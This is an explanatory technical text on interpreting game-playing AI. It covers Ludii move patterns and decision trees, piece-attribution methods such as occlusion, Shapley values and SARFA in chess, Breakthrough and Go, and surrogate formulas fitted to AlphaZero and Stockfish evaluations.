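Here r_error is the correlation between the error and both patterns matching together. r_overlap is the correlation between both matching together and one of them matching, with or without the other, and the program uses whichever pattern gives the stronger correlation. The first factor favors pairs that occur where the policy is wrong, and the second lowers the score of pairs that add almost nothing to one of their parts. For example, a pair with correlations of 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.04 and ranks below a pair with 0.25 and 0.2, which scores 0.20. The new pattern starts with a weight of zero.

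"White stone on one side" and "white stone on the other side" can combine into "between two white stones". Another combination can extend this to a move that completes a line of four.

### How to read a pattern on the board

A drawing of a pattern shows a fragment of the board with one move marked on it. In *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022), a star marks the cell where a new piece lands, and an arrow shows the move of a piece already on the board. Stones and pieces drawn on other cells must be present for the pattern to match. In related drawings, a small white square marks a cell that must be empty, and a shaded square marks a place that must lie off the board. A bare cell may be empty, occupied or missing. The whole pattern has a single weight, unlike a chessboard shaded with first-layer weights.

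The reader also has to imagine the picture shifted, rotated and reflected, because all these versions share the same weight. A pattern can still single out corners, which are especially valuable in Reversi, by requiring off-board places next to them. Ludii learns separate weights for each player, because a stone placed between two white stones helps White build a line but helps Black break one. Some patterns also include the opponent's last move, so the same position can have different priors depending on how the game reached it.

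Yavalath is a good test of such readings. A player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three first. Two of the patterns with the largest weights looked sensible to Soemers and colleagues, yet the program played Yavalath worse with its learned patterns than without them. One of the two blocks an immediate win by the opponent. The other completes a line of four, but only if an enemy piece is next to it. The rules don't require that piece, so the pattern misses some wins.

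### Does the guidance improve play?

The 2019 experiments compared the guided search with UCT, a standard form of MCTS that has no learned priors, giving each five seconds a move. The tests covered nine games, with Hex on two board sizes, and included 200 test games of each variant at five stages of training, the last after 200 games of self-play. The guided program won clearly more often than UCT in Breakthrough, Fanorona, Othello, Teeko and Hex on the full-size board. The gains were smaller in Connect 4, Knightthrough and small-board Hex, and there was no apparent change in Gomoku. In Breakthrough and Teeko, a program that chose moves using the patterns alone, without search, won about 40% of games against UCT.

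Matching patterns takes time and cut the number of search rounds in Yavalath to an eighth, but this explains only part of the failure. When the researchers hand-wrote three patterns, one for an immediate win and two for an immediate loss, and used them throughout the simulated games, the program won 93% of its games against UCT with a thirtieth of the rounds. Patterns can therefore express what matters in Yavalath, but self-play had not found a good enough set of patterns and weights.

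To isolate the effect of matching speed, Soemers and colleagues later gave four programs identical patterns and weights but different matching methods, and had them play each other at 30 different games. The slowest method won 35–38% on average, and the fastest, in its standard version, won 58–62%. A win rate therefore reflects both the patterns and the code that matches them, so a losing set of patterns may still contain good advice.

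### Why large sets become unreadable

By the end of training, a game can have between 472 and 852 patterns. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (2023), Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues trace the overlap between them to three causes. First, some patterns are made by combining others, and a combined pattern can match only where both its parts match. Second, a game's rules can make different patterns match the same moves. Chess pawns move diagonally only to capture, so "pawn moves diagonally" and "pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" match the same moves, apart from captures en passant. The two differ in Breakthrough, where pawns can also move diagonally onto empty squares. Third, the training games may not include the positions where patterns would differ. MCTS nearly always opens Tic-Tac-Toe in the center, so patterns that would differ after a corner opening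 rarely do in training.

As with correlated inputs in backgammon, each weight alone is then hard to interpret. For the two pawn patterns, weights of +3 and −1 have the same effect on an ordinary capture as +1 and +1. Sorting the patterns by weight and reading the top few, as in Yavalath, doesn't solve this problem.

### Distilling the patterns into decision trees

Soemers and colleagues instead trained decision trees to imitate the weighted sum. A tree tests whether one pattern matches a move, follows the "yes" or "no" branch to the next test, and ends with an evaluation of the move. At each branch, the training procedure picks the pattern that best separates the moves by the policy's rating. A pattern that duplicates an earlier test doesn't separate the moves any further, so the procedure leaves it out.

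The researchers tried trees with several kinds of output. The most faithful output is the logit, which is the total f from the formula above, but a logit of 3 is meaningless without the logits of the other moves. A second kind of tree gives the probabilities that the move is in the best quarter, the middle half or the worst quarter of the legal moves. A third gives the move's probability divided by that of the policy's most probable move. The simplest trees are chains of if-then rules, in which the first matching pattern determines the output.

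The tests covered 43 games, 13 on boards with at most 11 playable sites and 30 larger ones such as chess, Go and Hex. Deeper trees generally played better without search, and simpler judgements tended to weaken play. Logit trees came close to the full policy, while the if-then chains were usually the weakest.

Using the smaller trees in a search did not weaken play on average. The researchers played 150 matches against UCT in each of the 30 larger games, with one second per move. The table gives the results for logit trees.

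| Policy guiding MCTS | Most patterns it can use | Median win rate | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 | 1 | 61% | 64% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 7 | 69% | 70% |
| Tree of depth 5 | 31 | 63% | 66% |
| Tree of depth 10 | 1,023 | 67% | 59% |
| Full weighted sum | 472–852 | 69% | 58% |

The full policy does as well as the depth-3 tree in the median game but has a much lower mean, so it must do very badly in some games, probably because of the time it spends matching patterns. A seven-pattern tree can therefore guide the search better without being a more accurate description of what the policy learned.

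The training objective also mattered. An alternative objective that does not train the policy to copy the search's exploration produced stronger play without search. In the larger games, some single-pattern trees from policies trained this way played about as well as depth-10 trees from policies trained on visit shares.

### What the trees contained in Tic-Tac-Toe and Hex

In Tic-Tac-Toe, two trees that were each limited to one pattern learned different ones. The logit tree's pattern matches moves that block two enemy pieces in a row along an edge or through the middle. It also requires a position off the board, which is redundant on a 3 × 3 grid. The pattern in the tree that compares each move with the favorite matches a move to a cell with two empty diagonal neighbors on opposite sides. Only the center can satisfy this, so the pattern means "play in the center" unless pieces already occupy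 certain corners.

The Hex trees are less reassuring. The logit tree's first pattern matches every move in the second ring of cells from the edge and effectively bans these moves, giving them a logit of 4.16 against 25.86 for all others. The researchers know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it reflects the weak play of the programs that generated the training games. The three-class tree's first pattern matches nearly every move and is no help to a human player, because moves have a 0.98 probability of being in the middle class if they match and 0.93 if they don't. The third tree has a useful pattern, which rates a move at 0.22 instead of 0.01 if it interferes with a loose connection between two enemy stones, similar to a bridge intrusion but at longer range.

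All these trees are readable, but only someone who knows Hex could tell a tactic from an artefact. The same technique can describe parts of a deep network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and Medicherla (2025) fitted trees that explain over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

### Readable values and readable rules

Ludii's patterns rate moves. Two other readable forms differ in what they take in and what they return.

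| Form | Input | Output | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludii patterns, as a weighted sum or a tree | A position and a legal move | A rating or probability for the move | Choosing moves for MCTS to explore, or playing directly |
| JSON-Bag value function | The record of the game so far | A value for each player | Scoring the state after each possible move |
| Chess tactics as rules | A position | Suggested moves, or none | Comparison with engines' evaluations |

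JSON is a text format for structured data, and Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *JSON-Bag*, used it to represent whole games as counts of tokens. A token such as ".playerResources.Wood.2" records that a player has two wood. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana (2026), in *Game-Agnostic Value Functions through Automatic JSON Feature Extraction*, turned these counts into a value function. They average the token frequencies of all training games that player i won, which gives a prototype of winning play for that player. The value of the current game for player i is

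Vᵢ = (1 − dᵢ) / Σ (1 − dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the distance from the game so far to player i's prototype, and the sum runs over all players. With distances of 0.40 and 0.45 in a two-player game, the first player's value is 0.60/1.15 = 0.52. Since the input is the record of the game, two routes to the same position can produce different values, which a true evaluation function of the position would not allow.

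The program tries each move, scores the resulting state and plays the best, with no deeper search. The researchers tested it against programs that choose moves the same way but use the game's own score. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the program with the best settings averaged 0.98 in the card game Dominion, 0.66 in 7 Wonders, 0.63 in Connect 4 and 0.60 in Can't Stop, but −0.45 in Dots and Boxes and −0.72 in Sea Salt and Paper. In several games, most of the advantage came from selecting informative tokens. In Dominion, for example, the best result with all tokens was 0.23. In Sea Salt and Paper, the value of a hand depends on combinations of cards, which separate token counts cannot capture.

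This value function can be inspected because it uses a Jensen–Shannon distance, whose square is a sum with one term per token. One could list the tokens that bring a game closer to one player's prototype than to another's. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana report playing strength but no such list, so whether the tokens would make sense to a player remains untested.

Rules for chess tactics are the easiest of these forms to put into words. A fork rule in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) suggests a move if the moved piece then attacks enemy pieces on two different squares. The researchers wrote this rule by hand, based on chess literature. Programs can also learn such rules from examples, as Morales (1992) showed in *First-Order Induction of Patterns in Chess*.

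Readable rules can still suggest bad moves. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, adapted seven of Morales's patterns and tested them on 325,830 positions from online games. They measured how far the suggested moves fell short of an engine's best move, with the engine looking one ply ahead. All seven rules did worse than random moves when Stockfish 14 was the engine. The fork rule scored 676 and random play 328, where lower is better. Five of the seven beat random play when the engine was Maia, which is trained to imitate human players and was set to beginner level. They concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

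Krishnan and colleagues learned rules from 1,297 beginners' moves and tested them on 100 others. Judged by Stockfish 14, the rules' suggestions came closer to the beginners' choices than random moves did. The comparison may be unfair, however, because the measure adds up the errors of as many as three suggestions, and the random baseline apparently offered only one. The errors are weighted 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so three equally bad moves score 2.13 times as much as one. The 2026 study averages over the suggestions instead.

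Neither study used its rules in a search, and the rules could not replace Ludii's priors as they stand. Each rule gives a move only in positions it matches, and when several rules match, they may give different moves with no way to choose between them. The 2022 rules also look only one move ahead, so they miss a fork that first requires an exchange of pieces.

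## Measuring which pieces a score depends on

Weights and patterns describe how a function treats positions in general. Attribution methods examine a single position and give each piece a number for its effect on the score, to show, for instance, whether White's advantage comes from the active queen or the pair of bishops. A program can display these numbers as a saliency map by coloring the board, for example with red under the pieces that help White and blue under those that help Black. The methods can disagree about which piece matters most, but their maps look equally convincing.

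### Taking one piece off the board

Occlusion, the simplest method, removes one piece and scores the position again. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of piece x in position P as

vₓ = E(P) − E(P \ x)

where E is the evaluation and P \ x is the position without x. If E is measured from White's side, a positive value means that the piece helps White.

The formula works with either a search score or a static score. Tang and colleagues used Stockfish 17 at a depth of 20 plies, so their values reflect both the network and the search. Stockfish's "eval" command applies occlusion to the static score. The developers added this function in June 2021, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reprints their example, a position where each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. In that position, White's queen is worth +12.4 pawns and Black's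 only −5.04.

The values in this example add up to about +16.2 pawns, but the network's score for the position is +1.54. Occlusion removes one piece at a time, with all the others still on the board, so the values need not add up to the score and are not shares of it.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much a piece's value depends on its surroundings. They computed over 12 million piece values from grandmaster games and trained networks to predict them. A network given only the type, color and square of the piece was wrong by 78 centipawns on average, and one that also received a summary of the whole board was wrong by 65. The first network always gave a black bishop on g7 a value of −539. The second gave it −453 in a position where White's pawns blocked its diagonal and −950 in one where it was attacking. An average error of 65 centipawns is more than half a pawn, so the predictions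 can't replace values measured by removing the piece.

### Slopes, partial pieces and random boards

The gradient method calculates how steeply the score rises or falls when each of the network's inputs changes slightly. An input is normally 1 if a piece is present and 0 if it is absent, so multiplying each slope by its input leaves only the pieces on the board. The method is fast, but it measures the effect of a tiny change, and a piece can only be present or absent.

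Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, usually an empty board, to the real position x. For input j of a network F, the attribution is

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

At α = 0.5, every piece is half present. The attributions add up to the real position's score minus the baseline's.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many variants of the position, for example by removing random sets of pieces. It scores each variant and fits a weighted sum to the scores. Each piece's weight in the sum is its importance.

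These methods can disagree. For example, suppose White has two advanced pawns, a and b, and either one is enough to win. The score is F = min(1, a + b), which is 1 if at least one pawn is present and 0 if both are gone.

| Method | Importance of each pawn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | The other pawn still wins |
| Gradient | 0 | The score is already at its maximum, so its slope is zero |
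| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second |
| LIME | 0.5 | The four possible boards average 1 with the pawn and 0.5 without it |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | The pawn adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second |

The zeros correctly show that the score doesn't change if White loses any one of the pawns, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the pawns are unimportant.

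### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In a board position, the pieces take the place of the players. Start with only the kings, add the other pieces one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For piece i among n pieces, this equals

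φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and f(S) is the score of a board with the kings and the pieces in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the pieces in S come before i and the rest come after it.

Take an invented position with a white rook R, a white knight N and a black queen q. White's probability of winning depends on which of them are on the board:

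| Kings only | R | N | q | RN | Rq | Nq | RNq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Three pieces can be added in six orders.

| Order | Change from R | Change from N | Change from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, N, q | +0.40 | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| R, q, N | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| N, R, q | +0.35 | +0.10 | −0.65 |
| N, q, R | +0.22 | +0.10 | −0.52 |
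| q, R, N | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| q, N, R | +0.22 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| Average | +0.29 | +0.08 | −0.57 |

The three averages add up to −0.20, the difference between the score of the full position (0.30) and the score of the kings alone (0.50). Shapley values always add up in this way, so they divide the score among the pieces.

Removing the rook from the full position lowers White's chances from 0.30 to 0.08, a loss of 0.22. This is the occlusion result, which measures the rook's effect only when the queen is present and the rook can do little against it. The rook's Shapley value is higher, at 0.29, because it also includes the orders in which the rook is added before the queen, when it adds 0.35 or 0.40. Someone deciding whether to give up the rook needs the occlusion result, while the Shapley value is the rook's share of the whole score.

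Each extra piece doubles the number of boards to score. For positions with more pieces, programs use Shapley value sampling, which averages over a random selection of the orders in which pieces can be added to the board.

### Testing the methods on Breakthrough

In *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2022) compared seven attribution methods on the game Breakthrough, using a board with five columns and six rows. Pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. The first player to get a piece across the board wins. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 games of self-play and attributed its static value to the pieces. They used the five methods above and two related to integrated gradients. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input,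 and GradientShap averages slopes over several points between the baseline and the position.

The first test used 10,000 positions from self-play, grouped by the network's value. The program played each position to the end twice, once unaltered and once without the piece that a method ranked highest for the player to move. The table shows the most favorable group, in which the player to move won 90% of the unaltered games, and the most balanced group, in which that player won 51%.

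| Method | Wins after removal, from 90% | Wins after removal, from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50% | 31% |
| LIME | 51% | 34% |
| Shapley value sampling | 51% | 38% |
| DeepLIFT | 51% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 38% |
| GradientShap | 57% | 36% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 49% |

In the favorable positions, most methods found a piece whose loss roughly halved the player's chances of winning. The plain gradient did much worse at this, and removing its top-ranked piece in balanced positions hardly changed the win rate. Removing the lowest-ranked piece from the favorable positions left the win rate at 90–91% for every method. In balanced positions, removing the piece that Shapley sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate from 51% to 58%. Pálsson suggests that losing the piece may help a player avoid zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse.

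Occlusion has an advantage in this test because both measure the effect of removing one piece. Two further tests gave a different result. In one, the researchers took positions where the player to move was slightly ahead, removed that player's pieces one by one, starting with the least important, and played out the game after each removal. Rankings from LIME and Shapley sampling kept the win rate up longest, while those from occlusion and the plain gradient did notably worse. The example of the two pawns suggests that this is because occlusion can give both pawns a value of zero, so both may be removed early, and removing the second loses the win.

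The other test measured how much importance each method gave to the piece that eventually reached the far side, four plies before it won. LIME and Shapley sampling gave it the most, and occlusion gave it the least. But occlusion's low value may be correct, because if a second piece could also have broken through, removing the first would have changed the score little. The test shows which methods match a human reader's expectations, but not how well they describe the network.

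The researchers also fitted a second model to predict a piece's importance from simple facts about the piece. Its row was the best predictor for all three methods they show, so the maps reflect the aim of the game.

### Shapley values for chess pieces

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied Shapley values to Stockfish 17.1, using a common software package for estimating them. (Others have computed Shapley values for whole concepts such as king safety.) Centipawn scores are awkward for this purpose because they have no upper limit and engines represent a forced mate by an arbitrary large number. Spinnato therefore converted each score s into a probability:

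p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

A gain of 300 centipawns therefore raises p by 0.25 in an equal position but by only 0.02 when White already leads by 900. Spinnato calls p the probability that White wins, but it is closer to an expected result, since a dead draw also gets 0.5.

In one of his examples, a black rook on b5 contributes 0.32 to Black's side and a white rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's. He attributes the difference to mobility, because pawns restrict the black rook. Moving that rook to an open file and repeating the calculation would test this explanation. In another example, a white pawn on f4 has a value in Black's favor because White can give checkmate in several of the altered positions where the pawn is missing.

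Those checkmates show that the Shapley values divide a score produced by search, not by the network alone. Spinnato let Stockfish search each altered position for 0.1 seconds and the original for 5 seconds, so a piece can owe its value to a tactic that the network does not recognise on its own. Scoring the altered positions directly with the network would explain the network itself and be much faster. With 14 pieces besides the kings, there are 16,384 possible boards, and a network that needs less than a microsecond for each could score them all in a fraction of a second.

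Spinnato puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces when the search is included, a calculation that takes about five minutes on a laptop. In positions with more pieces, the sample may miss important combinations. He warns that a Shapley value is not the effect of removing a piece from the actual position, and that it does not indicate which piece a player should move or exchange. The method also cannot value a king, so it gives the king no credit in a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov where the best move was a quiet king move to g1.

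### Positions that no game could reach

Nearly every method so far depends on scores for positions that did not occur in the game, and some of these positions are impossible under the rules. In Stockfish's example above, it is Black's turn, and Black has a rook on h5 and a pawn on h4, with White's king on h1. The table gives the black pawn a value of +1.17, as if it helped White. That value depends on the network's score for the position without the pawn. But this position is impossible, because the rook would be checking White's king on Black's turn.

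Removing a piece can make a position illegal, and researchers handle this in different ways. Tang and colleagues skip any such piece. About 1% of their values are missing, partly for this reason and partly because Stockfish's results vary when it runs on several processors. Spinnato keeps both kings on the board and, if a position is illegal, gives the move to the other side. If it is still illegal, he scores it as 0.5.

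These repairs can distort the results. Suppose that the board with only the rook and queen in the earlier example had been illegal and had received a score of 0.50 instead of 0.20. The rook's Shapley value would rise from 0.29 to 0.34, the queen's would change from −0.57 to −0.52, and the knight's would fall from +0.08 to −0.02, making the knight seem to hurt its own side. In a position with more pieces, each board has less effect on the values, but more boards may need repair. Anyone publishing such a map should report how many scores were substituted and check whether the ranking of the pieces stays the same with a different substitute.

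Even a legal altered position can be unlike those the network learned from. Networks learn from positions that arise in play, and few games contain a full opening position with one side's queen missing. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, reject methods based on altered positions for chess because it is not obvious how to change a board and be sure that it stays close to the original for the model. Gradient methods don't entirely avoid this problem, since integrated gradients uses boards with partially present pieces, which are further from real chess than a board with a missing knight. Hammersborg and Strümke also found that the maps from GradCAM, a popular gradient method for images, do not necessarily apply to the whole position.

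The objection is less serious in some games. Pálsson points out that a game position is usually still valid after a piece is removed, whereas a photograph of a cat with its head blanked out is a damaged picture. This is especially true of Breakthrough, which has no king to expose. For chess, a useful test is to search a sample of the altered positions deeply and compare the results with the network's static scores. If the two disagree much more than for ordinary positions, the attributions probably reflect the network's errors on unusual positions.

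### Interactions between stones in Go

A separate number for each piece can't show that two pieces matter only together. This is a serious limitation in Go, where players place stones to surround territory and the strength of a stone depends on the shape it forms with others. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for such combinations in the value network of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. They measured White's advantage v as the logarithm of the odds that White wins, and calculated the interaction of each set of stones S:

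I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, and v(T) is the advantage with only the stones in T present. The formula gives the part of the score that appears only when all the stones in S are on the board. In the chess example, using probabilities for simplicity, the rook alone raises White's chances by 0.40 and the queen alone lowers them by 0.45. If these effects were independent, White's chances with both pieces would be 0.45, but they are 0.20, so the interaction between rook and queen is −0.25.

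The formula describes "and" relationships. Zhou and colleagues added "or" interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in a set is present. In the example of the two winning pawns, a single "or" term of +1 replaces three "and" terms: +1 for each pawn and −1 for the pair.

Because the number of subsets grows so quickly, the researchers analyzed only ten stones at a time, five of each color, and left the rest of the board fixed. Removing Go stones never leaves an illegal arrangement, since it only frees points around the remaining stones. But it can leave one side with far more stones than the other, which seldom happens in real games. KataGo's scores leveled off on such boards, producing spurious interactions among large groups of stones. To correct this, the researchers subtracted from the score a fitted amount for each difference in the number of stones. This made the interactions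 among large groups much weaker, but the results now describe an adjusted score.

After the correction, more than 90% of the possible interactions were small. About 100 to 250 were usually enough to explain the score of one position, and their sum closely matched the network's output when the researchers removed stones in every combination. This sparsity comes partly from the procedure, which lets each score shift slightly and chooses the split between "and" and "or" terms that minimizes the total size of the interactions.

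Even 100 interactions are too many to study, so Zhou and colleagues looked for coalitions, groups of stones that recur in many interactions. To score a coalition T, they took every interaction S that contains all of T and credited T with its share of the stones in S, |T|/|S|. Professional players, who were also co-authors, helped choose 50 coalitions and interpreted some of them.

Several shapes made sense to the players. In one position, a group of stones scored lower for White when it included a particular white stone, which the players agreed had been a low-value move. In another, two overlapping groups each scored higher than their union, and the players said that one stone was wasted once the other shape existed. Other results puzzled them. One group of three stones scored +1.00 for White, while a group that shared two of those stones scored −1.15. In a different game, replacing one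 stone in a group of four changed the score from +1.34 to −1.71.

The comparisons between larger and smaller groups are weaker evidence than they seem. In the chess example, the rook's coalition score is 0.29, the same as its Shapley value, but the score for the rook and knight together is only 0.03, even though the knight improves White's chances on every board. The score falls because it excludes every interaction that contains the rook without the knight, including the 0.40 that the rook adds alone. A lower score for a larger group of stones therefore doesn't show that the additional stone was a bad move, even if the players had good reasons of their own for thinking so.

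### Explaining a move instead of a score

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) try to explain the choice of a move. In one of their examples, White plays a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen takes no part, but removing it lowers the score drastically, so a map of how much the score depends on each piece highlights the queen. Another problem is that removing a black pawn on c6 leaves the value of the bishop move unchanged but makes a different move more attractive.

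Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and combines two measurements. Let Q(s,a) be the engine's value for move a in position s, â the move to be explained, and s′ the position without the piece. The first measurement is the drop in the move's standing relative to all legal moves:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ exp Q(s,a)  and  Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

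The second measures how much the removal changes the standing of the other moves relative to each other. The program leaves out â, converts the other values into probabilities in the same way, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results after and before the removal. D is zero if nothing has changed. The importance of the piece is then

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

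Suppose there are three legal moves, worth 2, 0 and 0 pawns, so the best one has P = 0.79. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 9, so P doesn't change and the queen's importance is zero. If removing the knight lowers the best move's value to 0, P falls to 0.33 and the knight's importance is 0.62. If removing the black pawn raises the value of one of the other moves to 2, P falls to 0.47 and the pawn's importance is 0.45, only slightly less than the 0.48 it would be without the second measurement. In this example, SARFA therefore removes the queen's effect completely, but not the pawn's. The results also depend on the unit of Q. In centipawns, the same moves would be worth 200, 0 and 0, and P would be almost exactly 1.

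To check the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the players' choices better than two earlier methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and one by Iyer and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.92, which means SARFA ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one 92% of the time.

They then gave fifteen puzzles to forty club-level players, with or without a map.

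| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 25% | 102 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but these figures contradict that. Both earlier methods seem to have hurt players' performance. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

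SARFA succeeded partly because its maps were good hints, marking the pieces involved in a solution the engine had already found. A chess teacher's map could have helped just as much without revealing anything about the engine. The chess tests also used Stockfish 10, which still had a hand-written evaluation, so they are evidence about explaining a search program's moves, not about what a network has learned.

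SARFA, like occlusion, can't show that a move depends on an empty square or an open file, because it only removes pieces. Puri and colleagues propose adding pieces as well, so that a program could measure the importance of an open file by blocking it.

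## Fitting a simple formula to a network's scores

Attribution explains the score of one position. To learn which features affect a network's scores in general, one can fit a short formula, called a surrogate model, to its scores over many thousands of positions and study the formula's weights. These weights describe the network only to the extent that the formula's predictions match the network's scores, so they mean little without a measure of the fit.

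### The procedure

1. Collect a large sample of positions and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Record the network's static score for every position, from the point of view of the player to move.
3. For each position, compute the quantities that will appear in the formula, such as the difference in the number of knights or a term from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation.
4. Find the weights that predict the scores with the smallest error.
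5. Predict the scores of the positions set aside, and calculate the share of the variance that the formula explains:

r² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v is the network's score for a position, v̂ is the formula's prediction and v̄ is the average score. An r² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and an r² of 0 means the formula does no better than always predicting the average.

Running the same procedure on a function whose contents are already known is a useful check. If the formula can't recover those contents, the procedure is at fault, not the network.

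### Piece values

When the formula contains only differences in piece counts, its weights show how much each piece adds to the network's score. If a pawn gets a weight of 80 and a knight 248, the knight is worth 3.1 pawns. Dividing by the pawn's weight removes the unit, so one can compare networks that score in different units. But an error in the pawn's weight then shifts all the other values.

A network like AlphaZero's needs a slightly different formula, because its value always lies between −1 and 1:

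v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b)

Each d is the player's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens minus the opponent's, and the tanh function flattens large totals. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2, a queen has a weight of 1.8 and b is zero, an extra pawn gives an expected result of tanh 0.2 = 0.20 and an extra queen gives tanh 1.8 = 0.95. The queen's result is only 4.8 times the pawn's, although the true ratio, given by the weights, is nine.

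Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used this formula in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, a study of regular chess and nine variants. They fitted it to the results of AlphaZero's games against itself, so the values depend on AlphaZero's search as well as its network. The table compares three of their fits with the usual textbook values and with values that Tang and colleagues obtained by removing pieces and searching with Stockfish 17.

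| Source of the values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero's results, regular chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero's results, no castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| AlphaZero's results, pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Stockfish 17, removing pieces | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

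Sideways moves make pawns stronger, and the values of all the other pieces fall, as expected. In regular chess and the five variants that barely change how pieces move, the rook's value ranges from 4.76 to 5.63, so a difference of a few tenths of a pawn between two fits may mean little.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted the formula to the network's value output at successive stages of training. They used 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing. To estimate the piece values, they kept only positions where the two sides had different numbers of at least one piece type, since the formula predicts tanh b for all the others, whatever the piece weights. The values settled close to the usual ones after 128,000 training steps.

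They then replaced the piece counts with six terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, dividing each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to influence the value at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, looked at games between successive versions of the network. He found that the version from 16,000 steps valued material only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His independent judgement makes it more likely that the weights reflect real changes in what the network had learned.

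### Human concepts in Stockfish's scores

Stockfish 14.1 is convenient to study because it contains both a neural network and the old hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, scored the same 100,000 positions with each. They sampled the positions from a data set that Leela Chess Zero had generated.

When the formula used only piece counts, the fitted piece values for both functions were close to the textbook ones. The values were slightly higher for the hand-written function, especially for the queen, and slightly lower for the network. Pálsson infers in his dissertation that the network gives more weight to other things, such as piece activity. The lower values don't establish this, because they are measured relative to a pawn and would also fall if the network valued pawns more.

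The researchers next fitted a weighted sum of all thirteen hand-written terms. It explained 99.9% of the variance in the hand-written function's scores, which confirms that the procedure works, since that function is itself a sum of these terms. It explained 49.7% of the variance in the network's scores.

They calculated Shapley values to measure how much each term contributed to r², just as Shapley values can measure how much each piece contributes to the score.

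| Term | Neural network | Hand-written function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnability | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The other five terms, one for each type of piece except the king, have values of 0.003 or less for the network. Winnability mainly lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win.

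Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full formula. The hand-written function's values do, totaling 1.000, but the network's thirteen values add up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, and the paper doesn't explain why. This makes the claim that human concepts explain half of the variance less certain.

Dividing each value by its column's total gives a fairer comparison. King safety then makes up 2.5% of the network's total and 8.6% of the hand-written function's, so the large gap remains. Material makes up 55% and 57%, respectively, so there is little sign that the network relies less on material than on the other terms. Winnability rises from 15% to 25%.

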